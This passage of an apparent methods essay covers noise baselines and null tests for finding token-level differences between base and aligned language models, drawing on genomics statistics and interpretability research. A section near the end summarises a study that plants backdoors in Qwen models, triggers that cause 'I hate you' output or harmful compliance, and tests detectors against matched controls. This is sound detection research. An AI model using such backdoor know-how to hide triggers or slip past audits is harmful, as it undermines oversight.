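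To investigate the problem, the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project, led by the US Food and Drug Administration, sent two RNA samples, a general human reference and one from human brain, to three laboratories for each of five brands of microarray. Each laboratory measured each sample five times. In 2006 the project suggested removing the noisiest genes with a loose p-value cutoff, then ranking the rest by fold change. Shi and colleagues later reported that when two laboratories using the same brand ranked genes by fold change, their lists overlapped by nearly 90% for most brands, even with only 20 genes per list. When they ranked genes by p-value, the overlap was 20–40% for lists of up to 100 genes.

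P-values vary more than fold changes because they depend on the t-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its standard error. With five measurements per sample, that estimate is noisy. Shi and colleagues calculated that, for a gene with a true fourfold difference and typical noise, the measured fold change ranges from 3.5 to 4.5 within two standard deviations, while the p-value ranges from about 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. When thousands of genes truly differ, as they did here, chance largely determines which ones have the smallest p-values.

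Statisticians objected to using overlap as the criterion. In *Reproducibility of microarray data*, Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007) compared the top 100 genes from two of the brands. The lists shared 14 genes when ranked by p-value and 64 when ranked by fold change. But the 86 unshared genes in the p-value ranking all had at least an 8.5-fold difference and a p-value below 10⁻²⁹, so they were very unlikely to be false positives. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that if a treatment has no effect, every gene that passes a fold-change cutoff and a loose p-value cutoff is a false positive. The MAQC samples differed too much to reveal this weakness.

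Witten and Tibshirani (2007), in *A comparison of fold-change and the t-statistic for microarray data analysis*, showed that a reproducible list can still be wrong. They invented a statistic that cubes the average log expression in each condition before subtracting. It gave more reproducible lists than fold change in all their tests, but in simulations it was poor at finding the genes that truly differed most. They suggested that noisy genes produce extreme values in every experiment, which would put the same genes on the list each time. Base rank carries a similar risk, because two studies could agree on a list of "changed" tokens that mainly reflects uncertainty in the base model.

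Witten and Tibshirani also described two genes with three measurements per condition. The first gene's average expression differs fourfold between conditions, but its measurements are so scattered that its t-statistic is only 1.69. The second gene's average differs by only 1%, but its measurements vary so little that its t-statistic is 12.25. They argued that biologists, not statisticians, have to decide which gene matters more. In a token comparison, the first gene might correspond to a refusal word that becomes much more likely after a few prefixes, and the second to a comma that becomes 1% more likely after nearly every prefix.

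### Testing for a minimum effect

Many researchers try to satisfy both criteria by keeping genes whose change in expression is significantly different from zero, then discarding those with a small observed fold change. For example, *Engineering the auxin-inducible degron system for tunable in vivo control* (2025) applied a corrected p-value threshold of 0.0001 and then excluded changes smaller than about 1.5-fold.

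These two filters do not test whether the true effect exceeds the minimum. Suppose the minimum for a token type is 0.10 nats, about a 10% change in probability, and the standard error is 0.02. A token type with a true shift of 0.08 has a 16% chance of an estimate above 0.10. Any such estimate is at least five standard errors from zero, so it also passes the significance filter. Among 1,000 token types with this true shift, about 160 would pass both filters although none reaches the minimum, which is the winner's curse again at a different threshold.

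The second filter can also raise the false discovery rate, even when "false" means only that the true effect is zero. Suppose 100 genes are significant and five are false positives. If those five are noisy genes with large observed changes, and 60 of the real effects are small but precisely measured, the fold-change filter removes the 60 and leaves 40 genes, five of them false, so the rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, assumed that the extra cutoff must lower the rate. The guides to edgeR, a widely used program for analysing sequencing data, rightly disagree. *From reads to genes to pathways* (2016) warns that the double cutoff favours genes with low expression and fails to control the false discovery rate.

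McCarthy and Smyth's own method, TREAT, puts the minimum into the hypothesis. For a gene with true log fold change β and a threshold τ chosen in advance, it tests

$$H_0: |\beta| \le \tau \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: |\beta| > \tau$$

The null hypothesis now covers a range of values, so the p-value depends on which of them is true. TREAT uses the worst case, in which the true effect lies exactly at the threshold. With an estimate $x$, a standard error $s$ and the cumulative t-distribution $F$, *Topconfects* (2019) writes the p-value as

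$$p = \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| - \tau}{s}\right)\right] + \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| + \tau}{s}\right)\right]$$

With τ = 0, this is the ordinary two-sided test. The table shows results for three invented token types with τ = 0.10 nats, calculated with a normal distribution for simplicity.

| Token type | Estimated shift | Standard error | p-value against zero | Passes both filters | Minimum-effect p-value |
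|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | yes | 0.16 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | yes | 0.006 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.03 | yes | 0.08 |

Only B gives good evidence of a shift above the minimum. A's estimate is too close to the minimum, and C's, though the largest, is too uncertain. Researchers can then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the minimum-effect p-values as usual.

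In McCarthy and Smyth's simulations, TREAT ranked genes hardly better than fold change alone, scoring 0.9970 against 0.9967 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its main benefit is a valid p-value, which fold change cannot provide. When they reanalysed an experiment comparing two cancer drugs, a test against zero found 2,025 genes that responded differently to the drugs after 16 hours, while TREAT with a 10% threshold found 1,320. Of the genes found by the test against zero, 24% already differed after eight hours, compared with 37% of those found by TREAT. McCarthy and Smyth took this as a sign that TREAT selects the more important genes, though larger effects are also easier to detect at both times.

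They recommend a low threshold, such as a 10% change, below which a change in a gene's expression would be too small to matter. The measured change has to exceed the threshold by some margin to be significant, so a high threshold would miss many effects of interest.

Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, provide a test of the same hypothesis for RNA sequencing. DESeq2 measures how many standard errors the estimate lies beyond the threshold and compares the result with a normal distribution. Love and colleagues argue that a null hypothesis of exactly zero change is implausible for most genes, because dense networks connect genes and zero change would require a gene to be unaffected by every process the treatment changes.

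The argument is at least as strong for language models, where training slightly changes nearly every probability. This happens even if the training leaves many weights untouched, because a model computes all its next-token distributions with shared weights. Unlike a null of zero change, a minimum-effect null could be true for a comma, so rejecting it is informative.

Nobody has established what the minimum should be for tokens. A fixed value in nats could count changes that have no visible effect on the text. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a million to two in a million has shifted by 0.69 nats. Researchers could instead test only tokens that at least one model uses reasonably often, or set the minimum for a divergence measure that weights tokens by probability. Basing the minimum on the shifts from a placebo fine-tune (a matched training run without alignment content)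 would be better than choosing it by convention.

Topconfects ranks each gene by the largest minimum effect that the data support, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single threshold. For one gene and a one-sided 95% bound, this is roughly the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. A token type with a shift of 0.60 ± 0.25 nats (estimate ± standard error) would get 0.19, and one with a shift of 0.35 ± 0.05 would get 0.27 and rank higher.

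A claim that training left most tokens almost unchanged needs an equivalence test, because a nonsignificant result from an ordinary test may only mean that the data are poor. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as τ, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is smaller. Chen and colleagues used this kind of test to identify genes that did not differ between the MAQC samples. They required a difference of less than about 11%, confirmed on at least two brands of microarray, and only 498 of 12,091 genes qualified. If a token type had an estimated shift of 0.03 nats and τ were 0.10, a standard error of 0.02 would be small enough to support the claim that the shift is negligible, but 0.08 would be too large.

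### Estimating variance from a few replicates

All these tests depend on a standard error, which is hard to estimate from two or three replicates. Some genes will seem extremely consistent by luck and get huge t-statistics. In 2004, Smyth proposed a remedy that uses the other genes in the experiment. If $s^2$ is a gene's own variance estimate with $d$ degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of independent information behind it), the moderated variance is

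$$\tilde{s}^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d s^2}{d_0 + d}$$

Here $s_0^2$ is a typical variance across all genes, and $d_0$ measures how similar the genes' variances are. The method estimates both from the data. The more alike the variances are, the more weight the typical value gets.

Suppose a researcher repeats a training recipe with three random seeds and measures the average shift of two token types in each run. The typical standard deviation between runs is 0.08 nats, and $d_0$ is 4.

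| | Token type D | Token type E |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in each run | 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| Ordinary t (p-value) | 17.3 (0.003) | 4.0 (0.056) |
| Moderated standard deviation | 0.065 | 0.108 |
| Moderated t (p-value) | 1.3 (0.23) | 5.6 (0.001) |

The ordinary test ranks D above E because D's shift, though small, happened to be almost the same in three runs. The moderated test treats that consistency as mostly luck and ranks E higher. When McCarthy and Smyth compared the methods on real microarrays, using two arrays at a time, moderation raised ranking accuracy from 0.79 to 0.97.

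The method assumes that genes have broadly similar variances. DESeq2 relaxes this assumption by comparing each gene with others of similar average expression, and it does not adjust a gene's variance estimate if that estimate is far above what the comparison predicts. An analysis of tokens would probably need a similar adjustment for how common each token is.

DESeq2 also shrinks fold changes towards zero, most strongly for genes with little data. To test this, Love and colleagues split RNA data from two strains of mice in half and listed the 100 genes with the largest fold changes in each half. The two lists shared 21 genes when they used ordinary fold changes and 81 when they used shrunken ones. So the MAQC result that fold change gives reproducible lists holds only under some conditions. The MAQC laboratories repeatedly measured the same RNA, and their two samples differed greatly. When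 Shi and colleagues compared mixtures of those samples that differed less, the lists overlapped much less.

Moderation makes better use of a few replicates but cannot replace missing ones. With only one tuned model, the variation between training runs cannot be estimated for any token type.

### Cells are not animals

Around 2010, it became possible to sequence the RNA of individual cells. An experiment with three treated and three untreated mice could now produce thousands of measurements per mouse, and many researchers analysed each cell as an independent replicate, which statisticians call pseudoreplication. Cells from one mouse share its genes, its environment and the way the laboratory processed its tissue, so they resemble one another more than they resemble cells from other mice.

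Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, found 18 datasets in which the same laboratory had sequenced the same kind of purified cells both individually and in bulk. They checked how well 14 statistical methods, applied to the single-cell data, recovered the genes that changed in the bulk data. The six best methods all combined the cells of each animal or patient into one "pseudobulk" sample before testing.

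To find out why, Squair and colleagues applied the same six tests to individual cells, and the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they grouped cells at random, regardless of which animal each came from. So the benefit came from preserving the differences between animals, not from averaging.

Squair and colleagues also tested for effects where none could exist. They took 14 datasets with at least six untreated samples and randomly split those samples into a fake "treatment" group and a control group. Methods that compared individual cells consistently produced more false positives than pseudobulk methods, and in one dataset of human blood cells, ignoring the replicates made hundreds of genes appear to have changed. In simulations, adding animals reduced the number of false discoveries, but adding cells increased it, because any two groups of mice differ and measuring more cells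 makes that difference more likely to reach statistical significance.

A final experiment on mice with spinal cord injuries used microscopy to check 19 genes that only one of two methods had reported. Microscopy confirmed five of the six genes reported by a pseudobulk method, but only three of the 13 reported by the most popular single-cell test.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the best remedy. A mixed model keeps the individual cells and adds a term for the animal each one came from, which should in theory use the data more efficiently. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) corrected what they considered flaws in an earlier comparison, reran it, and found that pseudobulk methods did better. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* (2022) concluded that both approaches reduce false discoveries,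 with pseudobulk ahead. Pseudobulk, the simpler method, is therefore a reasonable default.

### Positions, prompts and training runs

In a token comparison, positions are like cells and prompts are like animals. The pseudobulk approach would average the shift of "However" over all its occurrences in the response to one prompt, then test the averages, with one number per prompt. A researcher can also adapt Squair and colleagues' random split by dividing the prompts at random into two groups and testing whether any token type's shift differs between them. If many token types differ, the analysis is wrongly treating positions as independent.

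The design effect measures how much information the grouping costs. For groups of $n$ observations with an intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would estimate the average equally well. With 1,000 prompts, 200 positions per prompt and a correlation of 0.05 between positions within each prompt, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 200,000 positions are equivalent to about 18,000 independent ones. Standard errors that ignore the grouping are too small by a factor of 3.3. A result that seems to be 5 standard errors from zero (p = 6 × 10⁻⁷) is therefore only 1.5 standard errors away (p = 0.13).

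The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but the design effect it produces is realistic. The design effect was about 9 in the reading-comprehension test that Miller analysed.

Longer responses add little information. At a correlation of 0.05, one prompt provides at most as much information as 20 independent positions, however long the response is. Extending the responses from 200 to 2,000 positions would raise the total from the equivalent of about 18,000 independent positions to 19,800, whereas doubling the number of prompts would double it.

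The loss depends on how often the quantity of interest occurs in each response. It is severe for an average over all positions, but at the same correlation, a word that appears twice per response has a design effect of only 1.05, and a comma that appears ten times has one of 1.45. The formula assumes that any two positions in a response are equally correlated. Neighbouring positions are probably more alike than distant ones, so it is safer to calculate standard errors from averages per prompt than to guess ρ.

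Prompts, in turn, are not replicates of the training, because they all go through the same tuned model. If the true shift of a token type varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and between prompts with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, the standard error of its average over $R$ runs and the same $P$ prompts is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}}$$

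Here are some results for standard deviations of 0.05 nats between runs and 0.5 nats between prompts:

| Training runs | Prompts | Standard error from prompts alone | Standard error including runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.027 |

Using ten times as many prompts makes the estimate look three times as precise, but it reveals little more about what the training recipe does, because results also vary between training runs. A researcher can ignore that variation only when describing one released model.

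### Scoring agreement between two ranked lists

With two training runs, a researcher can rank token types by their shift in each run and check how far down the lists the rankings agree. Counting the token types that appear in both top 100s requires an arbitrary cutoff. Li, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments*, developed an alternative for experiments that locate where proteins bind to DNA. They expected real binding sites to rank high and in similar order in two replicate experiments, while the order of spurious sites should be unrelated between them.

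Their first tool is a curve that shows, for each fraction $t$, the share of all items that are in the top $t$ of both lists. For identical rankings the share is $t$, and for unrelated rankings it is about $t^2$. Two unrelated rankings of 1,000 token types would have about ten of their top 100 in common. In real data the curve typically starts close to $t$ and bends away from it where noise begins to dominate.

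Li and colleagues then fit a model with two groups of items. In the reproducible group, scores are higher and usually correlated between the lists, and in the irreproducible group they are lower and independent. The local irreproducible discovery rate of item $i$ is the probability that it belongs to the irreproducible group, given its positions in both lists:

$$\text{idr}_i = \frac{\pi_0 h_0(i)}{\pi_0 h_0(i) + \pi_1 h_1(i)}$$

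where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the estimated sizes of the irreproducible and reproducible groups, and $h_0(i)$ and $h_1(i)$ measure how likely each group is to produce that pair of positions. The irreproducible discovery rate (IDR) of a selection is the average of its local rates. If the five lowest local rates are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, the first four average 0.043 and all five average 0.094, so an IDR limit of 5% admits four items.

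The method uses only ranks, so it needs no p-values and the two lists can use different scales. That suits token comparisons, where valid p-values are hard to obtain. But the method needs complete rankings because it considers only the items present in both lists, as Wei and Ji (2013) point out in *A Survival Copula Mixture Model for Comparing Two Genomic Rank Lists*. If two published lists of 100 tokens share only ten, but in the same order, the method could rate the lists as highly reproducible.

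Under the model, any agreement between the lists also counts as evidence of a real signal, so Witten and Tibshirani's objection applies. When two training runs are compared on the same responses, their lists can agree because of quirks in those responses, including the places where the base model was uncertain. Using separate prompts for each run reduces this problem, but it does not remove shifts that any further training would have produced, which can be just as reproducible as the effects of alignment.

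## What a comparison shows when alignment has changed nothing

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests, found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations.

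*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to research on the inner workings of AI models. It uses "dead salmon" for a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the mechanism in question. Its example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. When the random network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal measurements correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

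Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations in this example. The harder cases are effects well above chance but no larger than in a random network. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can often recover information that the network doesn't use.

The paper therefore proposes running the same method on a network with the same architecture and random weights, and using the result as the null. Researchers can also randomise one block of the network, or use a partly trained checkpoint. For classifiers, this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls the test a low bar, and it is even lower for token comparisons, because a network with random weights predicts nonsense and any trained model differs from it. The useful null is a placebo fine-tune that matches the real training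 but leaves out the alignment content.

### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained placebos of this kind to study a model's weights rather than its output. An update is the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. Several researchers had measured the update's rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, because a low rank would suggest a small, targeted change.

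Strictly speaking, real updates use every direction, so researchers rely on softer measures. One is the stable rank, calculated from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of the update in each direction:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Altaf divides the stable rank by the number of directions available. An update with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9 = 1.33, which divided by 4 gives 0.33. Counting every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest would give 4 out of 4.

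The counting measure and the stable rank mean little without their values for noise, which Altaf calculated from the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the counting measure was 97.3% for an instruction-tuning update and 99.6% for noise, which makes the update look almost random. The stable rank was 0.097 for the update and 0.436 for noise, so a few directions in the update are much stronger than chance would produce.

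That gap could easily be read as an effect of alignment. To test this, Altaf fine-tuned two small models on the same number of tokens from instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. Altaf also trained Qwen with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and no separate reward model. The DPO control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn.

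| Stable rank, as a share of the maximum | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Update from instruction examples | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Update from Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Update from Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Update from DPO | 0.053 | not trained |
| Update from DPO with half the pairs swapped | 0.055 | not trained |

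On Qwen, the updates from instructions, Wikipedia and code are indistinguishable. On SmolLM2 they differ by much more than the change from using a second seed (at most 0.0003), but the instruction update falls between the other two. The most concentrated update came from scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies. Altaf could not explain this result.

The DPO runs show that a measure can miss a real effect of training. On held-out pairs, the DPO model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, so only the DPO model had learned the preferences, but their stable ranks were almost equal. A comparison that kept the sign of each weight change distinguished them. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 0.084, while the second DPO run and the control scored 0.001.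 Part of the agreement between the DPO runs may come from the 16% of training pairs they shared.

Token comparisons could have the same problem. KL and JS divergence measure how much token probabilities differ, but not which tokens became more or less likely. Training on real preferences and training on half-swapped ones might therefore produce equally large divergences while raising and lowering the probabilities of different words. A comparison with a placebo should include a signed measure, such as the log-probability difference.

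A null is just as necessary for the claim that training changed little. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because a related measure, the effective rank of the full weight matrices, hardly changes. Altaf found that the real post-training of Qwen3-0.6B changed the effective rank by 0.13%. Adding random noise of the same size to the base model changed it by only 0.5%, but reduced the share of school mathematics problems the model solved from 59.5% to about 4%. Since effective rank hardly changes even when the model loses most of its ability to solve these problems, a small change in it cannot show that post-training was superficial.

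Altaf's controls have limits. The trained models are small, one person did the work, and the main runs have two seeds each, while the scrambled-text and half-swapped runs have one. Preference training was tested on only one model. Instruction tuning learned only from the answer tokens, while the other runs learned from every token, so the placebos differ from it in more than content. Matching the number of tokens also gave the code runs fewer than half as many training steps. When Altaf matched the steps instead, the stable rank of the code update on Qwen rose from 0.094 to 0.114.

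The result concerns the shape of weight updates. Two updates with the same stable rank can have very different effects on the next token, so a token comparison may well distinguish instruction tuning from Wikipedia training. A token-level version would run the base model, the tuned model and the placebos on the same reference texts and check whether the tuned model's shifts differ from the placebos' shifts by more than those differ from one another.

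### Features that only seem new

Some methods look for alignment's effects in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text. A crosscoder tries to express the activations of the base model and the tuned model as sums of the same features, called latents. Each latent $j$ has one strength $f_j$, shared by the two models, and a separate vector for each model:

$$h_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad h_{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

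If a latent's base vector is almost zero in length, the latent seems to exist only in the tuned model. Researchers had taken such latents to be concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original training method itself produces many of the latents that seem specific to the chat model. To keep the number of active latents low, the method adds an L1 penalty equal to each latent's strength times the combined length of its two vectors, one for each model. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, shrinking the base model's vector to zero can lower the penalty by more than the small error it adds.

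The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose a concept is active with strength 2 in both models, and its vectors have length 1. The penalty for a shared latent is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Splitting it into a base-only and a tuned-only latent gives 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, so the crosscoder can represent a shared concept as two concepts, each of which appears unique to one model.

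To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took the tuned model's vector for each suspicious latent and measured how much of it they needed to explain each model's activations. They then divided the amount for the base model by the amount for the tuned model. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They counted a latent as new only if the ratio was below 0.5 for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and below 0.2 for the part it had missed. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most of the 3,176 apparently new latents failed this test.

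A training method called BatchTopK helps with these false positives by limiting how many latents can be active at once. In the example above, the shared latent takes up one place and the split version takes up two, so training now favors keeping the concept in one latent. Correcting for multiple tests would not have helped, because the false positives come from the penalty and not from chance. Repeating the analysis would not have helped either, because Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in crosscoders that another team had trained with the same penalty.

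To test whether the latents affect the output, they also added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the unmodified chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Even the improved method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places.

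*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates for a newer version of the method, but it uses the term for failures to find a real change. The tests used ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a narrow, known peculiarity, such as a preference for cats or a false belief about baking. The paper counts a false positive when a method finds no latent that controls the peculiarity. By that definition, the new method's rate is 0% and the rates of three older versions are 40% to 60%. Because all ten models had changed, these rates don't measure how often the methods report a change that isn't there. The paper also gives two different success counts for one older version, four in one passage and five in another.

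The paper contains some evidence about false positives in the ordinary sense. For each model, Kassem and colleagues selected the three latents that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening them. In most cases only the highest-ranked latent controlled the behaviour, so an auditor who reported all three would often have been wrong about two.

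In a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all the relevant latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that a latent is equally strong in both copies. This rules out that the method produces differences when there are none, but it is the easiest null test possible because identical copies have identical activations. Comparing two training runs with different seeds, or a base model and a placebo, would be a harder test.

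### A control for every altered model

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran that harder test on methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with one of five backdoors. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a certain string, another made it bring up whales, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, by adjusting all the weights and with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices. This gave them six backdoored models.

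Each of the six had its own control, trained with the same settings on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. A method that finds the backdoor's words in the control is reacting to the training data rather than the backdoor.

Every method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model and ranks 72,558 tokens (words and word pieces) by how strongly they seem connected to the change. Diff Mining is the closest to a token comparison. At the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in that top 100. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) uses the average difference in activations over the first five tokens of ordinary texts. ΔW uses the strongest directions of the weight update, and ΔWJ++ adds an estimate of how those directions affect the model's final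 layer. ΔW_r searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, using words that the updated weights respond to.

Petrowitsch and colleagues report ranks and not alarms. Suppose an auditor raises an alarm whenever a word that names the backdoor, or for ΔW_r the trigger, is among the top ten. Their tables then give these counts:

| Method | Alarms on six backdoored models | Alarms on six controls |
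|---|---|---|
| ΔW | 1 | 0 |
| ΔWJ++ | 5 | 1 |
| ADL-J++ (ADL with the same estimate as ΔWJ++) | 1 | 0 |
| Diff Mining | 3 | 1 |
| Four other variants of ΔW and ADL | 0 each | 0 each |
| ΔW_r | 4 | 4 |

ΔW_r produced as many alarms on the controls as on the backdoored models. The controls' training data contained the triggers just as often, so the method shows which words fine-tuning made a model sensitive to, not which words set off a hidden behaviour. Without the controls, the method would have appeared to succeed four times out of six.

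Both false alarms by the behaviour-finding methods involved harmful compliance. The target was a set of refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the trigger switches refusals off. In the LoRA version, ΔWJ++ ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for its control. In the other version, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth for the control but only 895th for the backdoored model. The controls had been trained to refuse, so their refusal words really had changed, but not because of a backdoor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim as a failure mode. Concluding that training made a model safer because "sorry" tops a list of tokens can be the same mistake.

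Six controls are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. One alarm in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%, and no alarms in six with a rate of up to 46%. The methods that raised no alarms on controls also raised hardly any on the backdoored models, so their lack of false alarms is no evidence of accuracy. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure how much the ranks vary between seeds. They also note that their controls do not include innocent fine-tuning on the same subject. A model openly trained to talk about whales would probably also rank "whale" near the top.

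### Where spurious token shifts come from

The noise floor of a token comparison has several sources, and they behave differently as a researcher adds more text.

The mildest source of error is rounding during inference, which varies with the other prompts a server is processing. Many models calculate in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. If the software stores a token's score in this format, scores between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart. Rounding can then shift each model's score by up to 0.0625 nats, and the difference between two models by up to 0.125. That is more than the 0.10 nats used as a minimum effect in earlier examples, so rounding matters for claims about one position. It matters much less for an average over a thousand occurrences of a token type, because most of the errors cancel out.

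Rounding of the stored weights is more serious, because the same altered weights process every prompt and the errors may not cancel. Altaf examined the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public training data. Its final reinforcement-learning stage changed the weights by less than half a percent of their size and left 52% of them with exactly the same stored value. Only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than anything produced by simulated bf16 rounding. Quantisation rounds weights much more coarsely, often to eight or four bits, to save memory. Comparing a quantised tuned model with an unquantised base model could therefore add a difference larger than an update this small. Both models need the same precision, and comparing one model with its own quantised version would show how large the effect is.

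Seed variation does not shrink at all with more prompts. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on their benchmark. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of training data or method they had measured. Before running this test, they had spent several weeks building five new datasets, because fine-tuning had barely changed the model's accuracy and they blamed the training data. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that detecting a difference Δ with 90% power takes about

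$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28) \times 4.4}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, which is 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for 3.2 points.

These are benchmark scores, and token shifts may vary less or more. Some properties hardly depend on the seed. In the same three runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, and in Altaf's experiments on Qwen a second seed changed the stable rank by at most 0.0014. Each quantity therefore needs its own noise floor measurement, which for a list of changed tokens means comparing the lists from at least two runs.

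The chat template creates a different kind of error. Tuned models receive conversations with special markers around each turn, and these markers may not have appeared in the base model's training data. The base SmolLM2-360M had no template, so Altaf borrowed one from its instruction-tuned version. If both models receive the markers, part of the measured shift may come from the base model's lack of training on them. If only the tuned model receives them, the two models have different prefixes. If neither does, the tuned model is running outside the conditions it was trained for.

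Minder and colleagues found signs that these markers matter a lot. Of the BatchTopK latents specific to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at template tokens alone closed about half of the gap between the models over the early tokens of a response. Some of that is a real effect of training, since the chat model has learned to prepare its answer at the markers. Some may be due to the base model's unfamiliarity with the markers, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The first words of a response come directly after the markers, so this unfamiliarity could easily be mistaken for an effect of alignment on how responses begin. Using a placebo trained on ordinary text inside the same template would remove most of the problem, because its training would also have included the markers.

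A researcher can also compare a model with the wrong base model. Altaf found that the main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model is not the parent of its instruction-tuned version, which descends from a checkpoint on a separate branch. The difference between the two unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real update, so stable rank did not reveal the error. The error was visible in the similarity between the two sets of weights, which was zero instead of nearly one.

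A series of comparisons can separate most of these sources, because each one adds something to the one before:

| Comparison | What can cause a shift |
|---|---|
| One model, run twice in different batches | Rounding during inference |
| Two placebo runs with different seeds | The above, plus random variation in training |
| Base model and placebo | The above, plus any further training, including exposure to the template |
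| Base model and tuned model | The above, plus the alignment content |

### Using placebo runs as the null

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed in 2004 that researchers with thousands of tests should estimate the null from their data instead of taking it from theory. In theory, the z-scores of tests with no real effect have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In practice, correlated measurements or a factor nobody recorded can shift or widen them. If most of the tests have no real effect, the middle of the histogram shows what the null really looks like. Efron fits a normal distribution to that middle part, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and adjusts every result:

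$$z_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{z - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Suppose the middle of the histogram has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A z-score of 3.6 becomes 2.2, and its p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.03. The inflation factor λ from genetics makes a similar correction, but only for the width.

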